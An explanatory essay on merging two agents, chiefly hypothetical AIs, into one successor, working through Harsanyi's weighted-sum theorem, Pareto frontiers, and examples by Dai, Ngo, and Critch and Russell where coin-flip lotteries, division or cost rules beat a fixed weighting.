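# Merging two agents by lottery: coin flips over goals and fair chances

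## Merging two agents' goals into one: the terms and Harsanyi's theorem

Two agents that want to use the same resources for different things can fight over the resources, divide them, trade, or merge. In a merger, the two agents (the parties) build a new agent (the successor). They agree on the goal it will pursue, give it their resources, and leave it to act for both. Most writing on mergers concerns advanced AI systems, because two programs might be able to check a third program's goal in a way people cannot check each other's motives. The underlying theory is older and comes from decision theory and social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking.

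The usual way to merge two agents is to give the successor a weighted sum of their goals. The main support for this method is a theorem about social welfare that the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Such a successor can end up serving only one of its makers, so some writers propose a randomized merger, in which a coin toss decides whose goal the successor receives. The coin toss recalls an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967, that a fair chance seems to matter in itself and an agent of Harsanyi's kind gives it no weight.

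### Why two agents would merge

The case for merging rests on comparing its costs with those of trade. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or become one company. Trade involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, and some good deals never happen because each side knows things the other does not. Becoming one company avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm have different interests from its owners. Dai suggested that AI systems could escape agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that optimizes a weighted average of their utility functions, check its goal once during construction, and transfer their information and physical assets to it. He thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI runs, and he speculated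 that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Agents might also merge to avoid a war. The LessWrong page *values handshakes* describes two hypothetical superintelligences that can each predict who would win a war and how, which makes fighting it redundant. The loser might also destroy everything before it was defeated. Merging into one agent that holds both sets of values, weighted by each party's strength, looks better to both.

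All of this assumes that the parties can write down their goals exactly and verify them. As a simple example, party A wants paperclips, party B wants staples, and both need the same material. The example comes from a later message, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), in which each AI counts it as a full success if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its own item, and as a complete failure otherwise. At most one party can succeed, because two 60% shares would add up to more than the whole universe. Both would fail if a destructive war ruined the material, or if they split it evenly and got 50% each. The possibility of joint failure gives A and B a reason to cooperate.

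### Reading a utility function off choices

We can judge how well an arrangement serves A or B with a utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for an agent. The agent's choices between lotteries determine this scale. A lottery here is any option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, such as leaving the umbrella at home on a day with a 50% chance of rain.

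*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the procedure with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best, then strawberries, then coconuts. The banana gets utility 1 and the coconut gets utility 0. To find the strawberry's utility, we offer the person a choice between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that gives a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. The strawberry's utility is the probability of a banana at which the person is indifferent between the two. If that probability is 50%, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If it is 10%, the strawberry has utility 0.1, and the person likes bananas much more than strawberries. The scale can also include fruit the person likes more than bananas or less than coconuts. For someone who finds a banana as good as a 50% chance of grapes, with a coconut otherwise, grapes have utility 2.

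The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, because the banana and coconut were chosen as endpoints for convenience. If the coconut is set at 10 and the banana at 50 instead, the strawberry moves from 0.5 to 30. The new number is always 40 times the old one plus 10, and every choice the person makes stays the same, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. In a merger, A's full success and B's both score 1 only because both scales were set that way, so the two 1s do not stand for equal amounts of anything. Harsanyi noted that even two people with identical preferences among uncertain prospects may differ in their absolute levels of utility, since preferences determine neither the zero point nor the scale.

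The procedure gives a coherent scale only for an agent whose preferences satisfy four standard conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are not circular. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it determines every choice. The fourth condition, the independence axiom, is that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which of them the agent prefers. That is, if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise to one that gives M with probability p and N otherwise, for any N and any p above zero.

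An everyday case shows the appeal. A guest prefers tea to coffee, and her host warns her that the kettle may be broken, in which case she will get water whatever she orders. She should still order tea, however likely the kettle is to fail. If it fails, her order makes no difference, and if it works, she gets the drink she ordered, and she prefers tea.

Harsanyi regarded a version of this axiom as the decisive one for obtaining a scale with meaningful distances rather than just an order of preference. He conceded that real people do not always obey it, for instance because some enjoy danger, and he relied instead on the preferences people would show under ideal conditions. This concession matters less for a merger than for human society, since the designers can choose what kind of agent the successor is. Much of the dispute about lotteries and fairness is over whether they should choose one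 that satisfies independence.

### Why a lottery never beats its best prize

An agent that meets the four conditions is an expected utility maximizer. It ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their utilities:

U(X with probability p, otherwise Y) = p·U(X) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the formula by substitution. Suppose a strawberry has utility 0.5 and an apple 0.3, so the strawberry is as good as a 50% chance of a banana and the apple is as good as a 30% chance of one, with a coconut otherwise. Independence lets the person replace each fruit in a coin toss between them with its equivalent. The toss then amounts to a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a coconut, which by definition has utility 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3.

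As p, the probability of X, rises from 0 to 1, the lottery's utility changes linearly from U(Y) to U(X), so it never exceeds the larger of the two. The numbers for A and B follow, with "waste" standing for every outcome in which neither succeeds.

| Option | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1 | 0 |
| Staples | 0 | 1 |
| Waste | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between paperclips and staples | 0.5 | 0.5 |

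A, which has no use for staples, values a 99% chance of paperclips at 0.99 and only certainty at 1. A successor that cares about both items might have a utility of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples. It would then value a fair toss between them at 0.5, less than paperclips for certain. If its utility were 0.5 for each, the toss would also be worth 0.5, the same as either item outright. No assignment of utilities makes the toss worth more than both prizes. Dai saw this as an obstacle to mergers, because the two parties may jointly prefer such a toss to either prize.

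### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi asked how a person should judge what is good for society. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies his result to an AI that has to act on several people's preferences. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI guided by what humanity would want on reflection. For two parties and a successor, the premises are as follows.

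1. A and B are expected utility maximizers, and so is the successor.
2. Whenever A and B both prefer one lottery to another, the successor prefers it too. This is the Pareto condition, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.
3. There is at least one pair of lotteries on which A and B agree in this way.

The conclusion is that the successor maximizes the expected value of

W = wA·UA + wB·UB

where UA and UB are the parties' utility functions and wA and wB are fixed numbers, neither of them negative. (A constant may come on top, but it affects no choice.) Since the unit of W is arbitrary, one can rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 and write them as w and 1 − w.

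The theorem's converse matters most to someone designing a successor. Suppose the successor maximizes expected utility but its utility function does not have this form, perhaps because the designers added a term that rewards equality between the parties. Then there is some choice in which it fails to take the option that both A and B prefer. The LessWrong post uses this as an argument against an equality term. It is hard to defend building an agent that overrules both its makers at once. One commenter replied, rightly it seems, that a theorem settles only what follows from its premises, and that a reader who dislikes the conclusion should look for the premise to reject.

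The proof is short and can be followed using an example with paperclips and staples. It adapts Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people sharing fruit.

If the successor prefers whatever A and B both prefer, it must also be indifferent whenever they both are. Suppose A and B are both indifferent between two lotteries, Q and R, and we mix a 1% chance of the fair toss between paperclips and staples into Q and a 1% chance of waste into R. A and B now both prefer the altered Q to the altered R, so the successor must too. The same holds however small the chance mixed in. If the successor had preferred the original R to the original Q, a small enough change would not have reversed that preference, so it does not prefer R. Repeating the argument with Q and R swapped shows that it does not prefer Q either, so it is indifferent.

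Now set the successor's scale. Waste gets 0. Write wA for its utility for paperclips and wB for its utility for staples. Take any other outcome X, and suppose for the sake of numbers that A rates it at 0.6 and B at 0.7. (The parties' goals need not be all or nothing for the theorem to hold.) Compare two lotteries:

- a fair toss between X and waste;
- a 30% chance of paperclips, a 35% chance of staples and a 35% chance of waste.

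The toss and the three-way lottery both give A an expected utility of 0.3 and B one of 0.35. Both parties are indifferent between the two, and therefore the successor is too. It scores the toss at half of W(X) and the three-way lottery at 0.3·wA + 0.35·wB. Setting these equal gives W(X) = 0.6·wA + 0.7·wB, which is the weighted sum. The same argument works for any other ratings, with some extra bookkeeping for ratings below 0 or above 1.

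Critics of the conclusion should examine that comparison closely. In the toss, A and B either both do fairly well or both do badly, whereas in the three-way lottery at most one of them gets anything. The Pareto condition requires the successor to treat the two gambles as equally good, because it depends only on each party's separate expectations and not on how their outcomes are correlated.

### What the premises require

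The signs of the weights depend on which version of the Pareto condition is assumed. Harsanyi assumed only that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. A successor that worked against A, with W = UB − UA, would satisfy this condition, and Harsanyi acknowledged that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. A version requiring the successor to prefer whatever both parties strictly prefer rules out negative weights but still allows a weight of zero, because a successor that simply adopts B's goal satisfies it. Two positive weights require a stronger condition, that the successor prefer any option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Philippe Mongin, 1994) sets out this result for the general case.

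The theorem has almost no content without the third premise, because the chance of waste gives the parties a common interest. If paperclips and staples were the only possible outcomes, A's gain would always be B's loss, and the two would never share a preference. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then produce the same behaviour as weights of 0.3 and 0.1, because only the difference between the weights would matter.

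The list also implicitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Dai gives an example in which they don't. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, so it tries. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, expects 1.35 from trying it, and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) studied the general problem of two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for them. He derived a rule that any policy must satisfy if no other policy would serve one player better without serving the other worse. Under this rule, the priority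 the machine gives each player can shift over time, whereas Harsanyi's weights are fixed. For A and B, it is simplest to assume shared beliefs.

According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), the collective utility function is still approximately a weighted sum when the Pareto condition is nearly met. This is somewhat reassuring, since a designer is unlikely to meet such a condition exactly.

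### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not fix wA and wB. In the proof they are the successor's own utilities for paperclips and staples, which the designers can set as they like. Equal weights have no special standing either. If A's scale ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same successor would need a tenth of the old weight on UA, so "both parties count equally" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk absorb the weights into the scales, so that the successor maximizes an unweighted sum.

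Mongin also notes that in the theorem's original form, which starts from one given set of utility functions, the weights may depend on that set, and making them equal requires a separate assumption of symmetry between the individuals. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) likewise derives the weighted sum first, as a well-known interim result, and gets equal weights only by adding a further indifference condition on the planner. For A and B, the corresponding condition would be that the successor is indifferent between all paperclips and all staples, which makes wA equal to wB. But that condition is a judgment about the parties' claims and does not follow from any fact about their preferences. Weighting the parties in proportion to their strength, as *values handshakes* proposes, would give different weights that are equally compatible with the theorem.

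### Before and after the toss

Judgments of fairness can be ex ante, about the chances people have before a draw, or ex post, about what they end up with. Suppose A and B toss a fair coin for a prize they cannot split. Before the coin lands, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Afterward, one has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. The toss treats A and B alike ex ante, but ex post it leaves them as unequal as if someone had just given the prize to the winner.

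The two standpoints can also differ in the other direction. A coin that gives both parties a prize on heads and neither on tails gives each the same 0.5 chance, and the outcome is equal however it lands. Someone who cares only about ex ante fairness will be indifferent between the two coins, but someone who cares about ex post fairness will prefer this one.

Harsanyi's Pareto condition is ex ante, meaning that it compares the parties' expected utilities before any draw. His weighted sum has the same value whether one adds up the parties' expected utilities before the draw or averages the possible sums after it. For a coin toss over a single prize, both methods give (wA + wB)/2. Other measures lack this property. The utility of the worse-off party, for example, is 0.5 in expectation before the toss but 0 afterwards, whichever way the coin lands. With equal weights, the weighted sum for the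 toss also equals the sum for giving the prize straight to A. Diamond found it unacceptable to rank a fair chance for both parties equally with no chance for B.

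## Testing whether a fixed weighted sum will do

For some pairs of goals, a successor that maximizes a fixed weighted sum splits the resources sensibly, and a small mistake in the weight does little harm to either party. For other pairs, it gives everything to A or everything to B. Which happens depends on what the parties can jointly achieve, so a designer can work it out before building anything.

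### Plotting what the parties can reach

Each plan the successor could carry out corresponds to a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier consists of the points for which no other plan would give one party more without giving the other less.

For a fixed weight w on A, all points with the same weighted sum W lie on the line w·UA + (1 − w)·UB = W, which has slope −w/(1 − w). The slope is −1 when w = 0.5 and −1.5 when w = 0.6. In the second case, the successor would give up 1.5 units of B's utility for one unit of A's. Raising W moves the line away from the origin without changing its slope. The successor's optimum is the last feasible point, or set of points, that the line touches as W rises. The test compares this optimum with the pair of expected utilities that A and B would both accept.

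*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, sets out two standard results about where the line can touch. If both weights are positive, the optimum always lies on the frontier. (If one weight is zero, an optimum may lie off the frontier. A successor with w = 1 ignores staples, so it might destroy metal that A has no use for.) Conversely, every point on the frontier is optimal for some choice of weights if the set of reachable points, together with everything worse than them, is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. In many engineering problems this set is not convex, and no weights will recover some parts of the frontier.

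Parties that can toss coins always meet the condition for using a fixed weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, assume that an agent built for two people can choose at random between several plans before it starts. Following one plan with probability p and another otherwise gives each person the weighted average of their expected payoffs from the two plans, so the resulting point lies on the straight line between the points for those plans. Critch and Russell conclude that a plan is on the frontier exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum for some pair of weights.

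This is not a complete defence of the weighted sum, because a plan can be one maximizer among many. If the line touches the frontier along a whole stretch, every point on the stretch has the same score, and the successor has no reason to choose the one its makers agreed on over the others.

### A curved frontier

Suppose A and B share a stock of metal. A receives the fraction x, B receives the rest, and both have diminishing returns:

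UA = √x and UB = √(1 − x)

Half the metal gives a party about 71% of the utility that all of it would. Since UA² + UB² = 1, the frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin.

The successor maximizes w·√x + (1 − w)·√(1 − x). At the optimum, moving a little more metal to A must add as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

w / (2√x) = (1 − w) / (2√(1 − x))

Rearranging and squaring gives x/(1 − x) = w²/(1 − w)², and therefore

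x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Equal weights give each party half. With w = 0.6 the formula gives 0.36/0.52, so A receives about 69% of the metal. A's utility is then 0.83 and B's is 0.55, the point where a line of slope −1.5 touches the quarter circle. Even with w = 0.9, B keeps about 1% of the metal, because the first small amounts are worth so much to it. Moving w from 0.50 to 0.51 raises A's share from 50% to 52%.

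Parties on this frontier gain nothing from tossing a coin. A fair toss for all the metal would give each an expected utility of 0.5, while splitting it in half gives each 0.71.

The optimum can also move smoothly when there is nothing to divide. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) contains an example that we can read as two parties sharing one dial. B wants the dial at 0, A wants it at 1, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its favourite setting. The successor sets the dial at exactly w, A's weight, so an error of 0.01 in the weight moves the dial by 0.01.

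### A flat frontier

Now suppose each party's utility is proportional to the metal it gets, so that UA = x and UB = 1 − x. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would be like this if every kilogram made the same number of paperclips. The frontier is the straight line from (1, 0), where A has everything, to (0, 1), where B does. The weighted sum is

W = w·x + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·x

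At w = 0.51 the coefficient of x is 0.02, so W rises all the way to x = 1 and A gets all the metal. At w = 0.49 the coefficient is −0.02, and A gets none. An optimum that gives everything to one party is called a corner solution. At w = 0.51 the successor scores 0.50 with an even split and 0.51 by giving everything to A, so it takes away B's entire half to gain 0.01.

No weight makes an even split, or any split short of a corner, the successor's single best option. At w = 0.5 it is indifferent between all the splits, corners included, and at any other weight it prefers a corner. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, proved more generally that for almost every choice of weights, all the optimal plans give the same values on every objective, whatever the structure of the problem. With two objectives the exceptional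 weights are at most countable, so a weight drawn at random from a continuous range would practically never be one of them. On the quarter circle this is harmless, because each weight leads to a single sensible split, but on the straight line it means a randomly drawn weight would practically always lead to a corner.

A frontier can also curve the other way, towards the origin. This happens when the parties have increasing returns, so that half the metal is worth less than half as much as all of it. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, constructed two artificial design problems with oppositely curved frontiers, each with two quantities to minimize. He tried 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, on each problem. On the one that curved the wrong way for a weighted sum, every weight led to one of the two extreme designs, and none led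 to the balanced design, where both quantities were about 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other scoring formulas did reach designs in between.

For a merger, this is less of a loss than it seems. If we treat the balanced design's cost of 0.56 as a utility of 0.44, both parties prefer a fair toss between the two extreme designs, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Once lotteries count as options, the frontier is a straight line between the extremes, and the balanced design falls below it. Parties with increasing returns are therefore in the same position as parties with linear utilities, except that an actual split is worse for them than a toss.

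### Separate points

Some prizes can't be divided, such as a factory that can make either paperclips or staples but cannot switch between them. The useful outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which score w and 1 − w. The successor gives the factory to A if w is above 0.5 and to B if it is below. A fair toss scores 0.5 whatever the weight, so it ties with the two outcomes only at w = 0.5. On the graph, the lotteries between the two outcomes fill in the same straight line as in the metal example.

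Indivisible options do not always cause this trouble. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot can give a whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or give each of them half. Each assigns utility 0 to no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole one. Critch and Russell use the example to study people who disagree about a fact, but here Alice and Bob agree on all the facts. With weight w on Alice, the three options score 30w, 30(1 − w) and 20. Halving the cake therefore wins for every w between 1/3 and 2/3, so Alice and Bob need not agree on an exact weight within that range.

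A fixed weighted sum can lead the robot to cut the cake because each agent values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The point (20, 20) therefore lies beyond the line between (30, 0) and (0, 30), which passes through (15, 15). If half a cake were worth 15, the frontier would be a straight line, and if it were worth 10, no weight would lead the robot to cut the cake.

Even this well-behaved frontier has flat stretches. Suppose Alice is in a stronger position than Bob, and they agree on expected values of 25 for her and 10 for him. A lottery with equal chances of "all to Alice" and "half each" gives these values and lies on the frontier. It is optimal only at w = 2/3, where all to Alice, half each and the lottery all score 20. At w = 0.66 the robot cuts the cake in half, and at w = 0.67 it gives Alice the whole cake. Since the robot is indifferent at w = 2/3, no weight gives it a reason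 to carry out the agreement. The designer therefore has to check the frontier's shape near the outcome the parties want, as well as its overall shape.

Flat stretches are normal for an agent with a finite number of possible actions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies agents that act step by step in an environment whose next state depends on the current state and action. The set of outcomes these agents can reach has flat sides and sharp corners. Some corner always maximizes the weighted sum, but reaching an outcome partway along an edge requires the agent to randomize in one state.

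How much this matters depends on how long the frontier's edges are. Suppose A and B share a hundred materials, and the ratio of A's value to B's value differs from one material to the next. The successor gives each material to the party for whom its weighted value is higher. A small change in w then affects only the few materials near the dividing line, and the frontier is made of many short straight pieces that together look like a smooth curve. With only one material, the frontier is a single straight piece, and a small change in w can move all of the material from one party to the other. Agents with many goals, or with goals that draw on many different resources, are probably closer to the hundred-material case. The agents in the next two examples each want one thing.

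### Dai's paperclip and staple AIs

Dai made his proposal for merging AIs in July 2008. By September he had found a case where it fails, in which A needs at least 60% of the universe as paperclips and B needs at least 60% as staples.

The universe can be divided into shares of any size, but the two thresholds effectively make it an indivisible prize, because any split that gives A more than 40% but less than 60% fails both parties.

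A successor with equal weights values either success at the same amount. Since it cannot achieve both and cannot be certain of achieving either, it maximizes its expected utility by working on whichever goal has the better chance. Dai pointed out that this holds even if the difference is very small. To put numbers on it, suppose the successor would succeed at paperclips with probability 0.91 and at staples with probability 0.90, perhaps because staples take slightly more processing. The scores are then

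- paperclips: 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455
- staples: 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.450

The successor makes paperclips. A's expected utility is 0.91 and B's is 0.

B can do this calculation before it agrees to merge. If it refuses, there may be a war, in which it has, say, a 30% chance of getting its staples. That is better than no chance, so B refuses. Changing the weights only moves the problem to A. With these numbers, the successor switches to staples once A's weight falls below about 0.497, and then A expects to get nothing and refuses.

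Dai wrote that the AI with the worse prospects should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% probability of success. That seems right if the two are about equally strong and a fight between them would destroy little. In general, a party will accept no less than what it expects without a merger, which is its disagreement point. In the example, B's disagreement point is 0.30, but B would refuse an offer of zero at any positive threshold.

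As Dai states, the argument also requires that the parties know the probabilities of success before the merger. Suppose instead that one of the two items will be slightly easier to make, and that A and B think it equally likely to be either one. Their uncertainty then has the same effect as a coin toss: each expects 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455 from the equal-weight successor, so both can accept.

When the probabilities are known, an even chance of each project would suit both agents. It gives A an expected utility of 0.455 and B one of 0.45, well above the 0.30 each expects from war. But to choose this lottery of its own accord, the successor would have to prefer it both to a definite attempt at paperclips and to a definite attempt at staples. No expected utility maximizer does, because it never values a lottery above the lottery's best prize.

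Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into any rational AI yet willing to merge into what he called an "irrational" one, meaning only that it would break the rules of standard decision theory. He took the example as evidence that those rules are inadequate. He argued that they seem to have been designed for individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group. He therefore thought that we need a broader definition of rationality and should not expect the existing one to constrain AIs.

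The argument is right that, in this example, no fixed weighted sum that favours one project is acceptable to both parties. The further conclusion that their successor would be irrational is weaker, since A and B could toss a coin themselves and then build an ordinary expected utility maximizer with the winner's goal. That successor would satisfy every axiom. The two parties would still jointly prefer the lottery to either prize, and it is disputed whether it is satisfactory for the pair, rather than the successor, to hold that preference.

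### Ngo's cake

Dai's example relies on a sharp threshold, and one might suspect that the threshold causes the problem. A case that the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave in 2025 has no threshold and no risk of failure. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in the amount of cake they get, and they want to form a single expected utility maximizer whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs. There are only three successors they could build:

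1. one that weights Alice's utility more heavily and gives her all the cakes;
2. one that weights Bob's more heavily and gives him all the cakes;
3. one that weights them equally and does not care who gets the cakes.

Bob would reject the first and Alice the second. The third does not guarantee an even split, because the successor would not care how the cakes are divided. If there are 100 cakes and w = 0.5, giving each person fifty scores 50, and so does giving Alice all of them, so the successor might do either.

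This successor is also very easy to influence. Suppose a baker who is fond of Alice offers it one more cake, on condition that Alice gets them all. Accepting scores 0.5 × 101 = 50.5, while every way of dividing the original 100 cakes scores 50. The successor accepts, and Bob loses the fifty cakes he was hoping for, although the total rises by only one. A single extra crumb would have had the same result, because all divisions of the original cakes tie and any incentive, however small, breaks the tie. Someone fond of Bob could then reverse the allocation by offering a slightly larger crumb. Ngo considered all three successors unsatisfactory, the third because it is so fragile.

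The successor would turn down the same offer if Alice and Bob had diminishing returns, for example if each one's utility were the square root of their number of cakes. With the weights still equal, and leaving them out because they halve both sums, fifty cakes each gives √50 + √50, about 14.1, while 101 cakes for Alice alone gives √101, about 10.0. The baker would have to offer Alice 200 cakes, double the original supply, just to make the successor indifferent.

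A tie-breaking rule that tells the successor to divide the cakes evenly when the scores are equal would not protect the parties to a linear merger, because the crumb makes the scores unequal. The parties could instead add a term to the successor's utility function that rewards even division. A large enough term would resist the baker, but the successor would then sometimes overrule both its makers, which is the objection from Harsanyi's theorem. Ngo traced the difficulty to the merger itself, because once Alice and Bob have become one agent, it has no mechanism for respecting their interests separately. Other writers have replied that agents with truly linear utilities could gain from a successor that lets small differences in cost decide who gets the cake. That reply holds only if the parties are unsure beforehand whom the costs will favour, so it does not cover a baker who has already decided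 whom to favour.

### A small change in the weight

A designer can check for the problem without drawing a frontier by changing the weight slightly and seeing how much the allocation changes. The table shows the results of three neighbouring weights in the examples above.

| Case | w = 0.49 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, square-root utilities | A gets 48% | A gets 50% | A gets 52% |
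| Cake, half worth two thirds of a whole | half each | half each | half each |
| Metal, linear utilities | B gets everything | any split | A gets everything |
| One indivisible prize | B gets it | either party | A gets it |
| Dai's AIs, with chances of 0.91 and 0.90 | all staples | all paperclips | all paperclips |

In the first two rows, an error of 0.01 in the weight does little or no damage. In the other three, it can change the entire outcome, which is the sign that a fixed weighted sum will not do. Errors of that size are hard to avoid because the weight is negotiated and its meaning depends on the units the parties chose for their utility scales. If someone later decides that B's utilities should have been 5% larger, then in the linear case at w = 0.51, B's weighted utility exceeds A's and all the metal goes to B instead.

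*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a set of teaching notes, similarly warns engineers that adding up objectives with weights tends to lead to extreme solutions, so the method is risky for anyone who does not know the shape of the frontier in advance. A sweep like Frommann's, through all the weights from 0.01 to 0.99, is a quick way to find out. It should cover the whole range, since a jump may be far from the middle. For Critch and Russell's cake, the jumps are at 1/3 and 2/3, and someone who tried only weights near 0.5 would think the robot completely stable. If Alice and Bob had agreed on 25 for her and 10 for him, the weight matching their agreement would be exactly at one of the jumps.

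The jump also makes it hard to bargain over the weight. On a flat frontier, A gains nothing when its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.49 and gains everything when it rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Concessions that look substantial in the contract are therefore worthless unless they move the weight past 0.50, and neither party can concede that step without losing everything. They can't settle on 0.50 either, because the successor could then choose any point on the frontier, and the slightest change in payoffs would decide which.

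## Choosing between dividing, letting costs decide, betting and a lottery

When a fixed weighted sum would give everything to one party, A and B can instead divide the resource, have the successor serve whichever party costs less to serve, bet on a question they disagree about, or draw lots for the successor's goal. The choice depends on how their utilities grow with the resource, what they know about costs when they sign, and whether they hold the same beliefs. A designer can compare these options by the expected utility each gives the two parties at signing. By that measure the lottery is a last resort, because when another option applies, it usually gives both parties more.

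### Dividing the resource

Division works best when returns diminish. In the metal example with square-root utilities, half the metal gives each party a utility of 0.71, while a fair toss for all of it gives each an expected utility of 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the metal also gives a utility of 0.5, so A and B could throw away half the metal, share the rest equally and do as well as they would by tossing for all of it.

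The waste shrinks as returns come closer to being proportional. Suppose a party's utility from a share x of the metal is x raised to some power. With a power of 0.9, half the metal is worth 0.54, slightly more than the toss's expected 0.5. With a power of 1, the two are equal. With a power of 2, returns increase and half the metal is worth 0.25, so the toss is twice as good as the split.

These figures help to settle a 2025 dispute. Ngo had proposed that we understand an intelligent agent as a coalition of subagents, smaller agents that have their own goals and bargain with one another. A critic replied that such a coalition would be unstable. Subagents that bargained by maximizing the product of their gains would violate the independence axiom, and they might simply pick one subagent at random to lead. The whole agent would then pursue a single goal, as an ordinary expected utility maximizer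 does. Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. He granted that coalitions can collapse this way, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but added that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by those that don't. Another participant doubted that this would stay true once AI can do most human work.

Ngo is right in the quarter-circle case, since both parties prefer the split to the toss. He can also be right when every utility is linear, provided the parties value different things. Suppose each party's utility from a metal is proportional to the amount it gets. A gets 3 units of utility from all the iron and 1 from all the copper, while B gets 1 from all the iron and 3 from all the copper. A leader chosen by a fair toss takes both metals, so each party expects half of 4, which is 2. If A takes the iron and B the copper, each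 gets 3.

He is wrong where the frontier is a straight line between the two winners. This happens with a single resource and linear utilities, with a prize that can't be split, and with parties that have increasing returns.

"Very far" also overstates the loss when there are only two parties. If each party's utility runs from 0 to 1, a fair toss gives each an even chance of its best outcome, so each expects at least 0.5, and no agreement can give either party more than twice that. The loss can be much greater in a large group. A hundred subagents with square-root utilities would each expect 0.01 from a random leader and get 0.1 from an equal split. Ngo was discussing agents made of many subagents, so his remark applies better to them than to a merger of two.

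A random draw need not waste anything if the parties can bargain beforehand. Ngo suggested that subagents could settle disagreements over values by random ballot, in which each subagent's favourite option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. He noted that two subagents with different favourites then have a reason to move both their votes to a compromise. With the curved frontier, A and B would do this, each giving up an even chance of all the metal for a guaranteed half. With linear utilities, they would find no compromise that both preferred, and the ballot would remain a coin toss. Ngo also saw a drawback in that subagents win larger concessions by starting from extreme positions.

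Division has a practical advantage over the other remedies because it can work when the parties don't know each other's utilities. Ngo's example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. With the two metals, A can put two thirds of the iron in one pile and the rest of the iron with all the copper in another, so that each pile is worth 2 to A. B chooses the second, which is worth about 3.3 to B. A gets for certain what it would have expected from a random leader, and B gets much more, even though A knew nothing about B's tastes and had no reason to believe what B told it.

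Division also lets each party keep control of something. Ngo compared a full merger to a marriage in which one spouse makes every decision and takes the other's wishes into account. That arrangement could be on the frontier, because all the decisions would be consistent. The other spouse would still object, since nothing would force the first to keep considering those wishes. Ngo expected parties without that much trust to each keep some power and accept the waste.

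### Letting costs decide

Ngo considered it a defect that a successor with equal weights does not care who gets the cakes. A commenter replied that this indifference is useful, because if Alice and Bob are equally powerful and neither can predict who will be easier to make cake for, the successor can give all the cakes to whoever that turns out to be. A person whose utility really is linear in cake would swap a guaranteed half of the cakes for an even chance of slightly more than the original total.

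To see where the extra cakes come from, suppose A and B hand over one unit of a resource and the world is in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, the unit makes 2 cakes if they are for A but only 1 if they are for B. In the second state, the numbers are reversed. The table gives the number of cakes A can expect, and B's numbers are the same with the states swapped.

| Rule | First state | Second state | A's expectation |
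|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the cheaper party | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Give each party half the resource | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole resource | 1 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.75 |

The successor needs no special instruction to follow the first rule. With equal weights, it scores 1 for serving the party for whom the resource makes more cake and 0.5 for serving the other, so it serves the first. Each party expects a third more cake than it would get from a split or a coin toss, because the successor never uses the resource where it makes only one cake.

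The cost rule's advantage over a split depends on how much the costs differ. If a unit makes k cakes for the cheaper party and 1 for the other, each party expects k/2 cakes from the cost rule and (k + 1)/4 from a split. At k = 1.1 the cost rule gives about 5% more, and as k grows the ratio approaches two. The commenter pointed out that the successor will give some cakes to both parties if each further cake for the same party takes more resources than the last.

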